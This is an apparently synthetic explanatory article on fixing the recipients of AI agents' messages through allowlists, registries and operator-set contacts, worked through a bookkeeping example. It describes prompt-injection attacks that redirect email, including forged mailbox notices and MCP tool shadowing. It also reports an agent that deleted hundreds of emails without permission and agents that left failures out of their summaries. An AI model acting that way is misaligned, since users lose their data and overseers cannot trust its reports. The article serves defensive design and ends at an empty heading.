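# Fixing message recipients before dispatch: allowlists, registries and approved contacts for AI agents

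## How an AI agent's message gets its destination

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in steps, using other software such as a search function, a customer database or a mailbox. Many agents can write email, post in chat channels and pass requests to other agents. Each of these messages needs a recipient, meaning the person, mailbox, channel, account or agent that the message will reach. Someone writing an email by hand types the address or takes it from an address book, and usually looks at it before pressing send. In an agent, the address is often text that the model has just generated, and the sending software accepts it without checking.

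The alternative is recipient binding, which sets the recipient from a trusted source so that nothing the model writes later can change it. The source may be a contact that a company set in advance, a verified directory, or a choice the user made on screen. Binding matters more for sending messages than for most other agent actions, because once the receiving mail server has accepted a message, the sender has no general way to recall it.

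The operator is whoever deploys and configures the agent, and the user is whoever gives it tasks. They may be the same person at a small firm, but at a larger one the operator is typically an IT department that connected the agent to the company's mailbox and wrote its standing instructions, while the user is an employee who types requests and has never seen those instructions. Other people can affect the agent too, since anyone can write to a mailbox that it reads.

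### "Send Alex the June statement"

A fictional company with the domain example.com runs an accounts assistant, an agent that can search the company's contacts, read the accounts mailbox, fetch documents and send email. Ruth, a bookkeeper, types "send Alex the June statement." The company deals with two people named Alex. Alex Marsh, at alex.marsh@example.org, is a buyer for a customer, and the June statement lists what that customer owes. Alex Brandt, at alex.brandt@example.net, is the company's outside auditor, and auditors also ask for statements. Ruth means Marsh, and she didn't think to give a surname because she has been on the phone with Marsh all morning.

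The accounts mailbox also holds an email from the day before, signed Alex Marsh, saying that Marsh's address has changed to alex.marsh@billing.example. The email may be genuine, since customers do change addresses, and a company that ignored every such notice would end up sending statements to old ones. It may also come from someone who wants to read the statement and perhaps send Marsh a convincing false invoice afterwards. The agent can't tell which from the text of the message.

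### From the request to the mail server

The model receives Ruth's sentence along with a good deal of other text. In *Your Mailbox Is Mine*, a security study of email agents, Wu, Nan and colleagues (2025) divide such an agent into the model, the framework that assembles the prompt and runs the tools, and the email service that stores and sends the mail. They write the context from which the model picks its action at step t as C_t = ⟨P_sys, I_u, M_t, Ω⟩. P_sys is the system prompt, or standing instructions; I_u is the user's instruction; M_t is the mailbox content the agent has retrieved so far; and Ω is the set of available tools. In the accounts example, the operator wrote P_sys and chose Ω, and Ruth wrote I_u. M_t can contain text from anyone who has ever written to the accounts mailbox. Wu and colleagues point out that the same request can therefore lead to different actions, depending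 on which emails have arrived.

The model has only a first name, so the next step is a lookup. A search of the company's contacts returns both Alexes. A search of the mailbox for Alex's latest message returns the change-of-address notice. The model may request either search or both, or it may skip the lookup and make up a plausible address. Researchers have measured how often models get addresses wrong. Any search results are added to the context as text.

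The model then makes a tool call, a structured request that ordinary software carries out. "The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The model outputs the name of a tool and a set of arguments, and the application's code runs the operation and returns the result to the conversation. For an email, the arguments would be a recipient, a subject, a body and perhaps an attachment. The sample code in OpenAI's *Function calling* extracts the "to" and "body" values from such a call and passes both to a sending function. That function is a stand-in that only prints them, so the sample isn't evidence of how real products behave, but it does show that a minimal working version has no step that compares the "to" value with anything. OpenAI also recommends a strict mode, which holds the model's output to the declared format. Strict mode can guarantee that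 "to" is present and is a string, but all three addresses in Ruth's case are strings, so this guarantee doesn't distinguish between them.

An enforcement point is code outside the model that checks the tool call before the message reaches the mail server and can refuse the call. Whoever built the application decides whether to include one. Dispatch follows, when the message leaves for the mail server, chat service or remote agent. The mail server runs its own checks, mainly on whether the account may send and whether the address can receive. It has no access to Ruth's request, so it cannot detect that the message is going to the wrong Alex.

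### To, Cc, Bcc and the envelope

The Internet Engineering Task Force's *Internet Message Format* (2024), a draft revision of the basic email standard, defines three fields for an email's recipients. "To" holds the primary recipients. "Cc" holds others who are to receive the message, though its content may not be directed at them. "Bcc" holds recipients whose addresses the others should not see. Software may hide these addresses by deleting the Bcc line from every copy, by sending the Bcc recipients a separate copy with that line empty, or by sending each of them a copy that shows only their own address. In each case, a recipient's copy shows no trace of a blind copy sent to someone else.

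These fields belong to the content of the message, but the mail server delivers to the addresses in a separate envelope. Under the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), the sending software issues a MAIL command with the return address, one RCPT command for each recipient, and then a DATA command, followed by the message itself, including its To and Cc lines. The server accepts or refuses each RCPT address individually. According to the IETF's *SMTP* (2025), there is "no inherent relationship" between the envelope addresses and those in the header. Mail software ordinarily builds the RCPT commands from the three visible fields, so the addresses match. When they differ, the server uses the envelope, so a message whose To line reads alex.marsh@example.org goes to the auditor if the RCPT command contains the auditor's address. A check on an agent's email therefore has to cover every address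 that will end up in the envelope. If the code inspects only "to" and the tool also accepts "cc" and "bcc", the agent can still send to unapproved addresses through those two fields.

Even the envelope address does not fully determine who receives a message. It may belong to a mailing list, which the receiving side expands into many mailboxes and whose membership the sender generally does not control. A server may also forward mail silently to a new address, or answer a RCPT command with a code that supplies the new address. The IETF draft on SMTP warns that software should be certain the server is authentic before using such an answer to update an address book, because otherwise someone sitting between the two machines could redirect the mail. This warning closely fits the accounts example, since a sentence in the body of an email deserves even more suspicion than a mail server's reply.

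SMTP also has a way to handle the two Alexes. Its VRFY command asks a server to confirm a user name, and if the name fits several mailboxes, the server may reply that it is ambiguous and list the candidates. Under the IETF draft on SMTP, the client should normally show that result to the user. An agent could not rely on VRFY, because sites may disable it for security reasons, but the user should see ambiguous matches from an agent's contact search too. That search can return the same kind of list, and the model can then pick a name and continue unless someone has written code that stops and asks Ruth.

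Replies take their destination from the incoming message. If the message has a Reply-To field, that field gives the address to which the author "suggests that replies be sent". Otherwise, replies go by default to the From address. The writer of the incoming message therefore proposes where the answer goes, and the From line does not prove who that writer is. According to the IETF draft on SMTP, fairly casual users can forge a message that deceives a naive recipient, and later extensions that add authentication during transport generally authenticate one server to another, not the person writing.

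Chat services and messages between agents have simpler recipient fields. In chat, the destination is usually an identifier for a channel, a conversation or a user. A channel works much like a mailing list, in that its membership determines who reads a message, and in many services people who join later can read earlier messages. Display names can coincide, so an agent that looks up "Alex" in a chat directory runs into Ruth's problem again. Between agents, the destination is another agent's name or its endpoint, the network address at which it accepts requests. That agent may send messages of its own, with its own credentials, and so could relay the message to recipients the user never named.

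### Prompt injection

The person who wrote the change-of-address notice in the accounts example had no login, no access to the agent and no contact with Ruth, yet the notice may determine where the statement goes. This weakness is called prompt injection, and it occurs when an agent reads material containing text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. Willison (2022) proposed the term in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* and later credited a Twitter user with having coined it four months earlier. Willison attributes the weakness to "gluing together trusted instructions and untrusted input" in a single prompt. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to the models themselves. A language model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far,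 and nothing inside it keeps instructions and data apart.

A notice like Marsh's can state a new address, as an ordinary customer would, and leave the model to infer that it should send messages there. Because such a notice contains no instruction, it is harder to filter than text that gives orders.

*AgentRedBench* (2026), a set of security tests for agents connected to business software, includes a case close to this one. An email in the inbox asks for a reply to an address given in its body, and the attack succeeds if the agent's send call uses that address instead of the original sender's. *AgentRedBench* proposes taking the reply's destination from the source of the original message and never from the body. This works for replies if the source is trustworthy, but Ruth asked for a new message, so there is no earlier message to take an address from.

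### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an older form of the same failure. About eleven years earlier, at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, the compiler (the program that translates users' source code) had a licence to write files in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the request and the debugging output replaced the billing records. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it.

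Hardy traced the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its licence and its user, and no way to specify which it was using for each file. The user influenced the compiler by supplying a file name as text. Hardy's solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and authorises the program to write to it. The user passes this reference instead of a textual name.

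The accounts assistant closely matches this case, with its mailbox credential in place of the licence and the "to" field in place of the file name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what agents add to the old problem: the decision depends on a prompt and is probabilistic, the chain of authority runs through users, operators, sub-agents and services, and the hostile request arrives inside a document or email. In its worked example, a user asks a coordinating agent to summarise invoices in an inbox. One message contains text asking for a payment or for data to be forwarded, and the coordinating agent passes this request to a finance sub-agent without the restriction that the task is read-only. The finance tool receives a valid credential and executes the request. It can authenticate its caller, but it cannot detect that the request began as text in an email,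 because the request's provenance, the record of where a value came from, has been lost.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses the term more narrowly. It says a confused deputy arises when the agent is permitted to use a resource and the user is not, as when an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent that has it for everyone's salary. The Marsh notice does not meet that definition, because Ruth may send the statement and the person without authority is an outsider who never gave the agent a task. The wider sense suits recipients better, because the party choosing the destination is often not the user.

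### Why a free-text recipient field is the weak point

When a "to" field accepts any text, the model fills it in, and the model's output depends on everything in its context. Anyone who can add text to the context can therefore influence the address without a password. A statement can go to the wrong domain, such as billing.example, even when the credential, the mail server and the sending code all work as designed.

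Security engineers solved a similar problem for databases, SQL injection, in which data typed into a web form runs as a database command. Their solution, parameterised queries, sends the data separately so that the database never interprets it as a command. In 2022 Willison hoped for an equivalent for prompts, but by April 2023 he judged it extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models. David C goes further, calling the models "inherently confusable" and recommending deterministic safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) starts from the same premise, treating the model as an untrusted parser outside the application's trust boundary. It assumes that injection will succeed and examines whether the framework then executes the resulting call.

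That pessimism about models matters less for the recipient, because an address does not have to pass through the model. OpenAI recommends that developers not make the model fill in arguments they already know. If the application already has the order number, for example, the refund function should have no order number parameter, and the code should add the number. If Ruth had opened Marsh's customer record and typed "send the June statement" there, the application would have the address from the record, and the sending tool would need no "to" field. The notice in the mailbox might still mislead the model about other things, but it could not change where the statement was sent.

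Often, as in Ruth's actual request, the application does not know the recipient in advance. Three questions then need separate answers: whether the destination is permitted, whether it is the one the user meant, and whether it is still the same at dispatch.

A permitted recipient can still be the wrong one. Alex Brandt, the auditor, is an approved contact, so a check against approved contacts lets the message through, and a customer's debts go to the wrong person. If the notice is genuine, Ruth would want the message to go to Alex Marsh's new address, but no list contains it yet. An allowlist, which names the permitted addresses and refuses all others, deals with permission. So does an operator-fixed contact, a destination set in advance that the model can at most select and never type. A registry, a maintained directory that ties names to verified addresses, can show which address belongs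 to Alex Marsh, but it will list both Alexes, and only Ruth knows which one she meant. When an address first appears during the task, as Marsh's new one did, someone has to confirm it through a channel that whoever wrote the notice does not control.

The question about dispatch arises even when Ruth has answered the other two herself. Suppose the assistant proposes alex.marsh@example.org and she approves. The agent then searches the mailbox for the statement and also retrieves the change-of-address notice, and the model writes a new tool call with the new address. If the application recorded only that Ruth approved "sending the statement to Alex", the message goes out under her approval to an address she never saw. To catch the change, the code has to store the exact address she approved and compare it with the one in the final call.

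## What goes wrong when the model supplies the address

Comparing the address at dispatch with the one Ruth approved is worthwhile because models do write wrong addresses, for several largely unrelated reasons. Sometimes the model invents an address or guesses a real person's identifier. Sometimes every address is genuine but the combination is wrong. Sometimes an attacker supplies the address, or the rule that would have excluded it is no longer in the conversation. Each of these errors happens at a different step and leaves a different trace, and a log that records only "email sent" shows none of them.

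### Invented and placeholder addresses

In the simplest failure, the model has a recipient's name but fills in the "to" field without looking up the address. In 2024 this was among the six largest sources of error on WorkBench, a test of agents in a simulated office. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) traces the error to the tool's documentation, which contained the sample address name@example.com. Models imitated its pattern. At Ruth's company the same error would produce alex@example.com, an address on the firm's own domain that may belong to nobody, or to a third Alex.

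*Agent-Diff* (2026) is a benchmark of agents that use business software through its APIs. Its grading rubric distinguishes an identifier that the agent states as fact, without getting it from the user or a tool result, from a guess that the agent failed to check. A short program can often detect an invented address by searching the log. If the string in the "to" field appears nowhere earlier, the model made it up. The search should exclude the tool documentation, because the WorkBench placeholder appears there and would otherwise count as having a source.

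Sometimes the email tool rejects an address the model made up, before anything is sent. *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that write lessons for themselves after each task, reproduces a run in which the agent put the names "Sergei Kuznetsov" and "Viktor Kuznetsov" into the address field. The email tool returned "Invalid email address", and the agent then looked up the contacts and sent the message correctly. Nobody outside received anything by mistake, and the log of such a run shows the refused call.

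An invented identifier in a valid format gives no such warning. Chethan (2026), in *The Semantic Training Gap*, measured the problem in factory software. An agent running the open model Qwen3-32B queried production data through tools that accepted any text as an identifier. Asked about the bonding station, the agent searched for "BOND-1", but the station's real identifier was S4. The database returned no rows, and the agent reported excellent quality at the station that had the worst record on the line that week. Across 72 tool calls in six industry set-ups, the model invented 43% of the identifiers. When the fields drew their values from a maintained description of each plant, the rate fell to 0%. The 0% follows almost directly from the design, because a model that can only choose from a list cannot make up an entry. It does not show how often the model chose the right entry.

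We can infer little about how often this happens with email from one mid-sized model querying manufacturing data, but errors in email can also go unnoticed. A message sent to an invented address at a real domain may bounce, or it may reach a stranger. A bounce arrives after dispatch, when the agent may already have told Ruth that the statement is on its way.

### An identifier guessed for a real person

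In other cases the person exists, but the model attaches the wrong identifier to them. The error occurs between the lookup and the tool call, when the model converts a name such as "Helen" or "Alex" into an identifier the tool can deliver to. Business software makes this step difficult because the same colleague may have an email address, a user number, a calendar name and a chat handle, and each tool accepts only one of them.

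Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, simulated a company staffed by 11 agents in six departments and read the traces of failed tasks. In one, the instructions called for a meeting on the calendar "alice-primary". The model, GPT-5.4, passed alice@techcorp.com, which was plausible but wrong for that tool. The calendar service returned an error because no such calendar existed. The model did not try again, carried on with the remaining steps, and left the meeting out of its closing summary. In another run, a model invented a user ID for a colleague named Helen Zhou, so the task never reached her. Elsewhere, a personnel case went to the wrong person. GPT-5.4 passed only 10 of 31 evaluations in the role that handled email, calendar and chat, although some of those failures involved the wrong sender or a missing field rather than the recipient.

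The calendar mistake leaves an error message in the log, which a monitor could catch even though the agent's summary omits it. The misrouted personnel case is harder to find because the log shows a successful call. A reviewer has to compare the identifier with the name in the request, which requires a directory that links the two.

Lookups can also return too few results. The search tools in WorkBench return at most five, and Styles and Miller found that even strong models sometimes treated those five as the complete set. If a company had seven contacts called Alex, the model would see only five of them, perhaps without the one the user meant. The log would show a search with five results followed by a send, which would look routine to anyone who didn't know about the cap.

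After the Kuznetsov failure, the agent wrote itself a procedure. It would look up each name and, if several contacts matched, pick the best one by exact name, same city or most recent contact, and record the choice. It would ask the user if the result was still ambiguous, and check that the address contained an "@" and a domain before sending. Most of this is sensible. For Ruth's request, however, "most recent contact" favours whichever Alex wrote last, and the latest message signed Alex is the change-of-address notice. The address in it, alex.marsh@billing.example, passes the format check. Asking Ruth would help, but under this procedure the agent asks her only if the tie-breakers don't settle the choice.

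### Recipients merged or added

A message can go wrong even when every address on it is real and correctly matched to its owner. In July 2026 one user reported that an agent had put three lawyers on the same email thread, though a single account doesn't show how often this happens. Most email tools accept a list in the "to" field, so an agent told to "write to these three lawyers" can make three calls with one address each or one call with all three, and the tool's format favours neither. If the user meant to approach them separately, each lawyer now knows about the others, and any reply to all will reach the other two.

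The model can group addresses wrongly, for example by making one call to message three recipients when it should have made three. Every address in the log would have a proper source, so a check that examines addresses one at a time would pass all of them. Catching the error takes a rule about the whole message, such as a limit of one outside recipient unless the user asks for more.

Adding a recipient is a smaller version of the same mistake. If the accounts assistant can't tell which of two Alexes to write to, it could write to both, which would send details of a customer's debts to the auditor as well as the customer. Replying to all has a similar effect, because whoever wrote the earlier message chose the recipients.

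*An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026) describes failures of "audience awareness", in which information that may be harmless in itself reaches the wrong audience. The researchers, from the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea, gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee and handling a refund, with no attacker present. No agent completed every task both correctly and safely. When agents did finish a task, they often read information they didn't need or disclosed it to inappropriate recipients.

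Two scoring choices are relevant to what to log. The automated judge read the arguments of the sending call and did not rely on the agent's closing message. This matters because the reviewers also found agents whose claims did not match their actions. The judge also marked the related safety question as not applicable if an agent never sent the email. Otherwise, an agent that gave up halfway would have been scored as careful.

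### Error rates when nobody is attacking

The best recent figures for accidental errors come from the new WorkBench results. WorkBench simulates an office with a calendar, an inbox of 500 emails, website statistics, a database of 200 customers and a project board. Agents have 26 tools and 690 tasks, and the grader compares the final state of the office with the correct one. Styles and Miller measure task completion and also count harmful side effects, which are wrong actions the agent took, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

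In March 2024 the best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 43% of the tasks and caused harmful side effects in 26%. In June 2026 Styles and Miller ran 24 models, and the best, Claude Fable 5, completed 97.7% with side effects in 1.9%, or about 13 tasks. The side-effect rate was 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.9% for GPT-5.5, but 16.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5.4-mini, at 30.3%, and Mistral Small 4, at 44.3%, were both worse than the GPT-4 agent two years earlier. Price is only a rough guide to these rates. The open-weight Kimi-K2.6 cost about two cents a task and caused side effects in 6.8% of tasks, while Mistral Medium 3.5 cost three times as much and caused them in 30.4%. An operator who moves routine correspondence to a small model to save money may return to 2024 error rates without noticing.

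These percentages cover all side effects, including meetings booked when none was due, so they are not rates of misaddressed email. Styles and Miller report that this specific error has nearly disappeared. Current models look up the address, and the researchers saw GPT-5.5 send an email to an @example address only once.

The improvement is real but hard to measure exactly. WorkBench has been public since 2024 with no hidden tasks, so newer models may have seen the answers in training, and Styles and Miller therefore call the gains over time an upper bound. They also corrected faulty tasks, which alone raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57% under the same scoring method. The 2024 agents also had to write their tool calls in free text that software then parsed. Styles and Miller point out that a real inbox, unlike the simulated one, holds thousands of old messages and spam. The simulation also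 has nobody trying to redirect messages.

### Addresses taken from hostile content

A model may look everything up correctly and still write the wrong address, because an attacker has put that address in the text it reads. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which 839 participants sent emails to a simulated assistant. The assistant's user had asked only for a summary of recent messages or an answer to a question about them. An entry succeeded if it made the assistant send an email with the right content to an outside address that the organisers had chosen. The user had never asked to send anything, so that address could only come from the participant's email.

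The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 against two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, with defences that either marked the emails as untrusted data or tried to detect the attack. Fewer than 1% of roughly 371,000 entries succeeded from start to finish. But when a hostile email triggered the send tool, it also set the address about five times in six. Among entries that escaped detection, about 7,200 triggered the tool, 6,100 of them with the attacker's address. Among entries that a detector flagged, 34,000 triggered it, 28,600 of them with the attacker's address. None of the defences in that phase checked the destination address.

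Later models resist these attacks better, though unevenly. When the researchers replayed collected attacks on models that had not been in the contest, GPT-4o sent the unauthorised email in 58% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 47% and GPT-5, set to reason at length, in 22.8%. They then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from the patterns in the old ones. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini (18%) and 10 on GPT-5.2 (2%). The researchers did not refine the attacks that failed, so the figures are weak evidence of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

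Wu and colleagues found far higher attack success rates on models of the same generation. Their attack emails imitate technical notices from a mail system and present the unwanted action as a repair needed before the user's task can continue. These attacks succeeded in 73.54% of 480 trials across six models in four agent frameworks, while simple injected commands, the kind used in older tests, succeeded in only 4.58% to 8.13%. Against GPT-5.2, the success rate was 72.5%, compared with 2% for the new attacks from the LLMail-Inject team. The two set-ups differ in more than the wording of the emails, but the gap is a reason not to treat a model's resistance to one collection of attacks as evidence that it resists attacks in general.

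Two of the four goals in these trials depended on a recipient. In one, the agent forwarded private mail to the attacker. This worked in 92 of 120 trials, and Wu and colleagues counted a success only when the message arrived in the attacker's inbox. In the other, the agent sent a fraudulent message to one of the victim's own contacts, which worked in 81 of 120. The second attack is hard to stop with a defence based on known addresses, because the company would approve the recipient.

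Four models appear under the same name in both this study and WorkBench:

| Model | Harmful side effects with no attacker (Styles and Miller) | Successful attacks (Wu and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.8% | 57.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 17.0% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3.5 | 21.4% | 78.75% |

The columns measure different things, and the attack figures include goals that involve no recipient. Still, the model with the fewest accidents also resisted attacks best, and attacks on it succeeded more than half the time.

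Wu and colleagues then tested 63 working email applications with each of the six models, using their own accounts and invented private data. They counted all 378 combinations as hijacked, after an average of 1.84 attempts. About 90% of the applications carried out mailbox operations without asking the user to confirm each one.

An investigator can usually trace a hijacked send from its log. The address appears first in an incoming email and then in the "to" field, but not in the user's request or contacts. But an honest change of address leaves the same trail, so a provenance check can only flag the address for someone to confirm.

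### One connector changing another's recipient

Hostile text can also reach a model through tool descriptions. Many agents connect to outside tools through servers that follow a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Each server supplies a description of its tools, and the program the user works in puts all of these descriptions in the model's context together. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025) describes a test in which researchers connected the coding agent Cursor to a trusted server that sends email and to a second server whose only tool added two numbers. The adding tool's description contained an instruction to send emails to a different address. When the user asked for an email to a named recipient, the model entered the attacker's address in the trusted server's sending tool. Invariant Labs calls this shadowing. It is a variant of tool poisoning, the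 placing of malicious instructions in a tool's description.

The model never had to call the adding tool. The email server worked correctly and received a well-formed request. The user had given the right address, and the recipient changed only when the model copied it into the call. In the interaction log, the other address appeared only in that call's arguments, and the agent did not mention it to the user. An investigator with those arguments could see that the address didn't match the user's request. Finding the cause would also require a record of the tool descriptions from the time of the call, since a server can change its description after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs recommend that host applications pin each server's version and check its tool descriptions against a stored hash, a short fingerprint of the text.

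*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reproduced the swap in three host applications, Cursor, Windsurf and Cline, with every model tested except GPT-4o in Windsurf. Every host except Cline shortened the display by default, so a user saw only a confirmation that the email had gone out. Only Claude Desktop checked the parameters, and it did so inconsistently, sometimes showing a refusal but sending the message anyway. The study also found that when two servers offered a tool called send_email, Cursor ran whichever came first in its list, regardless of which one the model had chosen, so a message with the right address could go out through the wrong service. The products may have changed since the study.

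A connector can also alter a correct call after approval. The delivered message is then wrong, but the change cannot be detected from the agent's log because the arguments recorded there are still correct.

### A rule lost from a long conversation

Operators and users often try to prevent this with an instruction, such as "only write to addresses in the customer database" or "ask me before sending". The instruction is text in the model's context, which can fill up during long tasks. When it does, many agents replace older parts of the conversation with a summary, a process known as compaction.

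In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked the agent OpenClaw to suggest which emails in an inbox to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of messages. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. By her account, the routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but the real one was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped her instruction to wait. The AI Incident Database (2026) gives the same explanation, also based on Yue's account. She wasn't certain it was the full explanation, because she had earlier removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive and thought she might have missed some.

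This incident shows that an instruction held only in the conversation can be lost partway through a task. A rule about recipients would be just as exposed, although no message went to a wrong recipient here and the incident is not evidence about how models choose addresses. The failure would happen before the tool call, when the software rebuilt the context. An ordinary transcript might not reveal it, because the user's instruction would still appear there, so the log would have to keep the context the model actually received after compaction. OpenClaw later told Yue that it had written her requirement into its memory as a hard rule. The requirement is safer there, but it still depends on the model reading and following it.

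### Why a late address is weak even when models are accurate

A model that causes harm in 1.9% of ordinary office tasks may do worse under attack, because an attacker can choose the conditions and try again. Suppose that each hostile email has a 2% chance of success, the lowest rate in the newer LLMail-Inject tests, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of n emails succeeds is then 1 − (1 − 0.02)^n, or about 64% for 50 emails. Real attempts aren't independent, since an email that fails once may fail every time, and an attacker who finds one that works can reuse it. Neither the LLMail-Inject contest nor an ordinary mailbox penalises failed attempts. In the contest, the teams that eventually beat the strongest single detector, a second language model that judged each email, made about 506 submissions on average before their first success.

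The later the model fills in the "to" field, the greater the risk that the address is wrong. By then, more outside text has entered the context, and compaction may have replaced the original request with a summary. Each addition to the context is another chance for the address to change, and the message goes to the final version.

Styles and Miller report that the strongest model's remaining failures mostly involve harder reasoning and retrieval over several steps. A request like Ruth's, with an ambiguous name, two matching contacts and a recent notice that contradicts the records, is much closer to that kind of task than to "email Alex Marsh". People who have watched the agent send hundreds of simple messages correctly have little reason to check the difficult one closely, and the on-screen confirmation looks the same for both.

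The defences that Wu and colleagues tested suggest that the check belongs in code outside the model. Prompt warnings and detectors that used a language model hardly helped. Around 70% of attacks still succeeded, or 60.63% with the best of these defences, a prompt that told the model to distrust claims about the mailbox. A policy on which tools the agent could call for a given task reduced the rate to 26.67%. Their own prototype stopped all 480 attacks. Before acting on an email's claim about the mailbox, it asked the mail provider whether the claim was true, then checked whether the user's task allowed the proposed tool, recipient and scope. They built the prototype against this particular attack, so it should not be expected to stop every attack elsewhere. The recipient check is the part that also applies when there is no forged notice, but it works only if the code has a trustworthy recipient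 to compare with.

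## Contacts fixed by the operator

The operator can supply a trustworthy recipient before the agent receives any task. The operator of the accounts assistant already knows where many of its messages should go. For example, the month-end summary should go to the finance team, a reply to the person who wrote, and a statement to the customer who owes the money. The operator can put this information in the tool definition, the description of a tool's name and arguments that the application gives to the model. Four designs do this, ranging from a tool with no recipient field to one that lets the model pick from a short list.

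### No recipient field

```
send_month_end_summary(subject, body)
  code adds:  to = finance-team@example.com
```

The model writes the subject and text, and code adds the address from a setting the model can't change. A hostile email in the accounts mailbox may still distort the summary, but the tool has no recipient, "cc" or "bcc" field where the model could put a different address. An operator with a few regular destinations can define a separate tool for each.

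Microsoft (2026) gives similar advice for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents with little programming. It tells operators to restrict email actions to approved domains or hard-coded recipients, and to avoid letting the model choose recipients while it runs.

In Microsoft's older help page *Use plugin actions in Copilot Studio (preview)*, the AI by default fills each tool input from the conversation unless the operator sets a value. That value can be a literal, a variable or a formula, but only a literal is sure to stay the same, because a variable may hold whatever the user just typed. In one of Microsoft's training exercises, the agent asks for an email address and the flow puts the answer in the To field. This is harmless in training, but an operator who copied the flow into a public chatbot would let users send email to any address, even if the model made no mistakes.

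### Reply only to the verified sender

```
reply_to_this_email(body)
  code adds:  to = verified sender of the email that started this run
```

A customer-service agent can't use one fixed address, because it has to answer whoever writes in. But it doesn't need a recipient field if it only replies to the email it is handling. Code sends the reply to the message's sender and ignores any addresses in the body, the Reply-To field or the Cc line.

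"Verified" can reasonably mean that the receiving mail server's authentication checks passed for the domain in the address the code is about to answer. The From line alone isn't enough, because senders can forge it. The checks confirm the domain but not who wrote the email, so they are weaker than a login. An email that fails them can go to a member of staff.

The tool takes no thread identifier. If the model could name the thread, it could write to anyone who had ever emailed the company by picking an old conversation. The application should supply the thread, and each run should handle one email. Matthew Devaney's *Copilot Studio*, a guide to building reply agents for shared mailboxes, sets the trigger to fire once per email so that a run doesn't process several together. This also improves security by keeping one sender's text out of the context the agent uses to answer another.

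A reply-only tool doesn't protect against an attacker who emails the agent to get data in the reply. In July 2025 the security company Zenity Labs built a replica of a Copilot Studio agent that the consultancy McKinsey had made. *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes how an attacker's email containing a prompt injection led the agent to reply to the attacker with customer data. A reply-only tool would have delivered that message, because the attacker was the genuine sender of the thread. The agent should not have been able to read other customers' records in that run. The operator can prevent this by having code use the verified sender to identify the customer for every database lookup, so that whoever writes in can obtain only their own data.

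### Send to the address on file

```
email_signed_in_customer(subject, body)
  code adds:  to = accounts[session.customer_id].email
```

When a customer has logged in to a website or app, code can take the customer number from the session and fetch the address from the account, without relying on the model. If the customer types another address into the chat, the tool will not use it, even if the model accepts it as correct.

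Chat transcripts show why fixed recipients matter. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) reports that most chatbots will email a visitor a recap of the conversation. The article comes from Intigriti, a company whose clients pay outside researchers for reporting security flaws, and summarises a talk that Inti De Ceukelaire gave at the DEF CON security conference. The email contains a copy of the chat, half of which the visitor wrote. A visitor who can also influence the destination can therefore have the company's own support address send a deceptive message to someone else. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire say that most security teams would class such a finding as informative rather than urgent. De Ceukelaire's research into customer-service agents, which included the transcripts, earned more than $50,000 in rewards within a few weekends.

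Sending only to the address on file removes the open recipient field, but it would not have stopped one of the researchers' cases. There, a chatbot let people continue a conversation by email and accepted a forged sender as the real customer. The researchers got it to send a phishing message from the support address to the customer's real address, which was where the attacker wanted it to go. The design therefore needs a real login, and it works better if the email contains none of the visitor's words. The company could send a fixed notice that a transcript is ready and keep the transcript behind the login.

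The agent also must not be able to change the address on file. Some customer-service agents can edit profile details, and an agent that can also send messages to the address on file can reach any recipient by changing that address first.

### Select a contact identifier

```
send_to_contact(contact_id, subject, body)
  contact_id is one of:  marsh_buyer, brandt_auditor, finance_team
  code adds:  to = contacts[contact_id].address
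```

Ruth, the bookkeeper, writes to several people and chooses the recipient each time, so the accounts assistant needs a way to specify which one. With this tool, the model names a contact and code looks up the address.

An address field accepts any valid address, including alex.marsh@billing.example from the change-of-address notice, while the identifier field accepts only three values. A model misled by the notice can write the new address into `contact_id`, but the code will find no matching entry and refuse the call, unless it has a fallback such as treating an unknown identifier as an address and sending anyway. The agent in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents* wrote lookup advice for itself, but that advice is in the prompt and doesn't restrict the address field. A company with thousands of contacts will need longer lists, rules for matching addresses,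 and perhaps a directory that someone else maintains.

### Petnames

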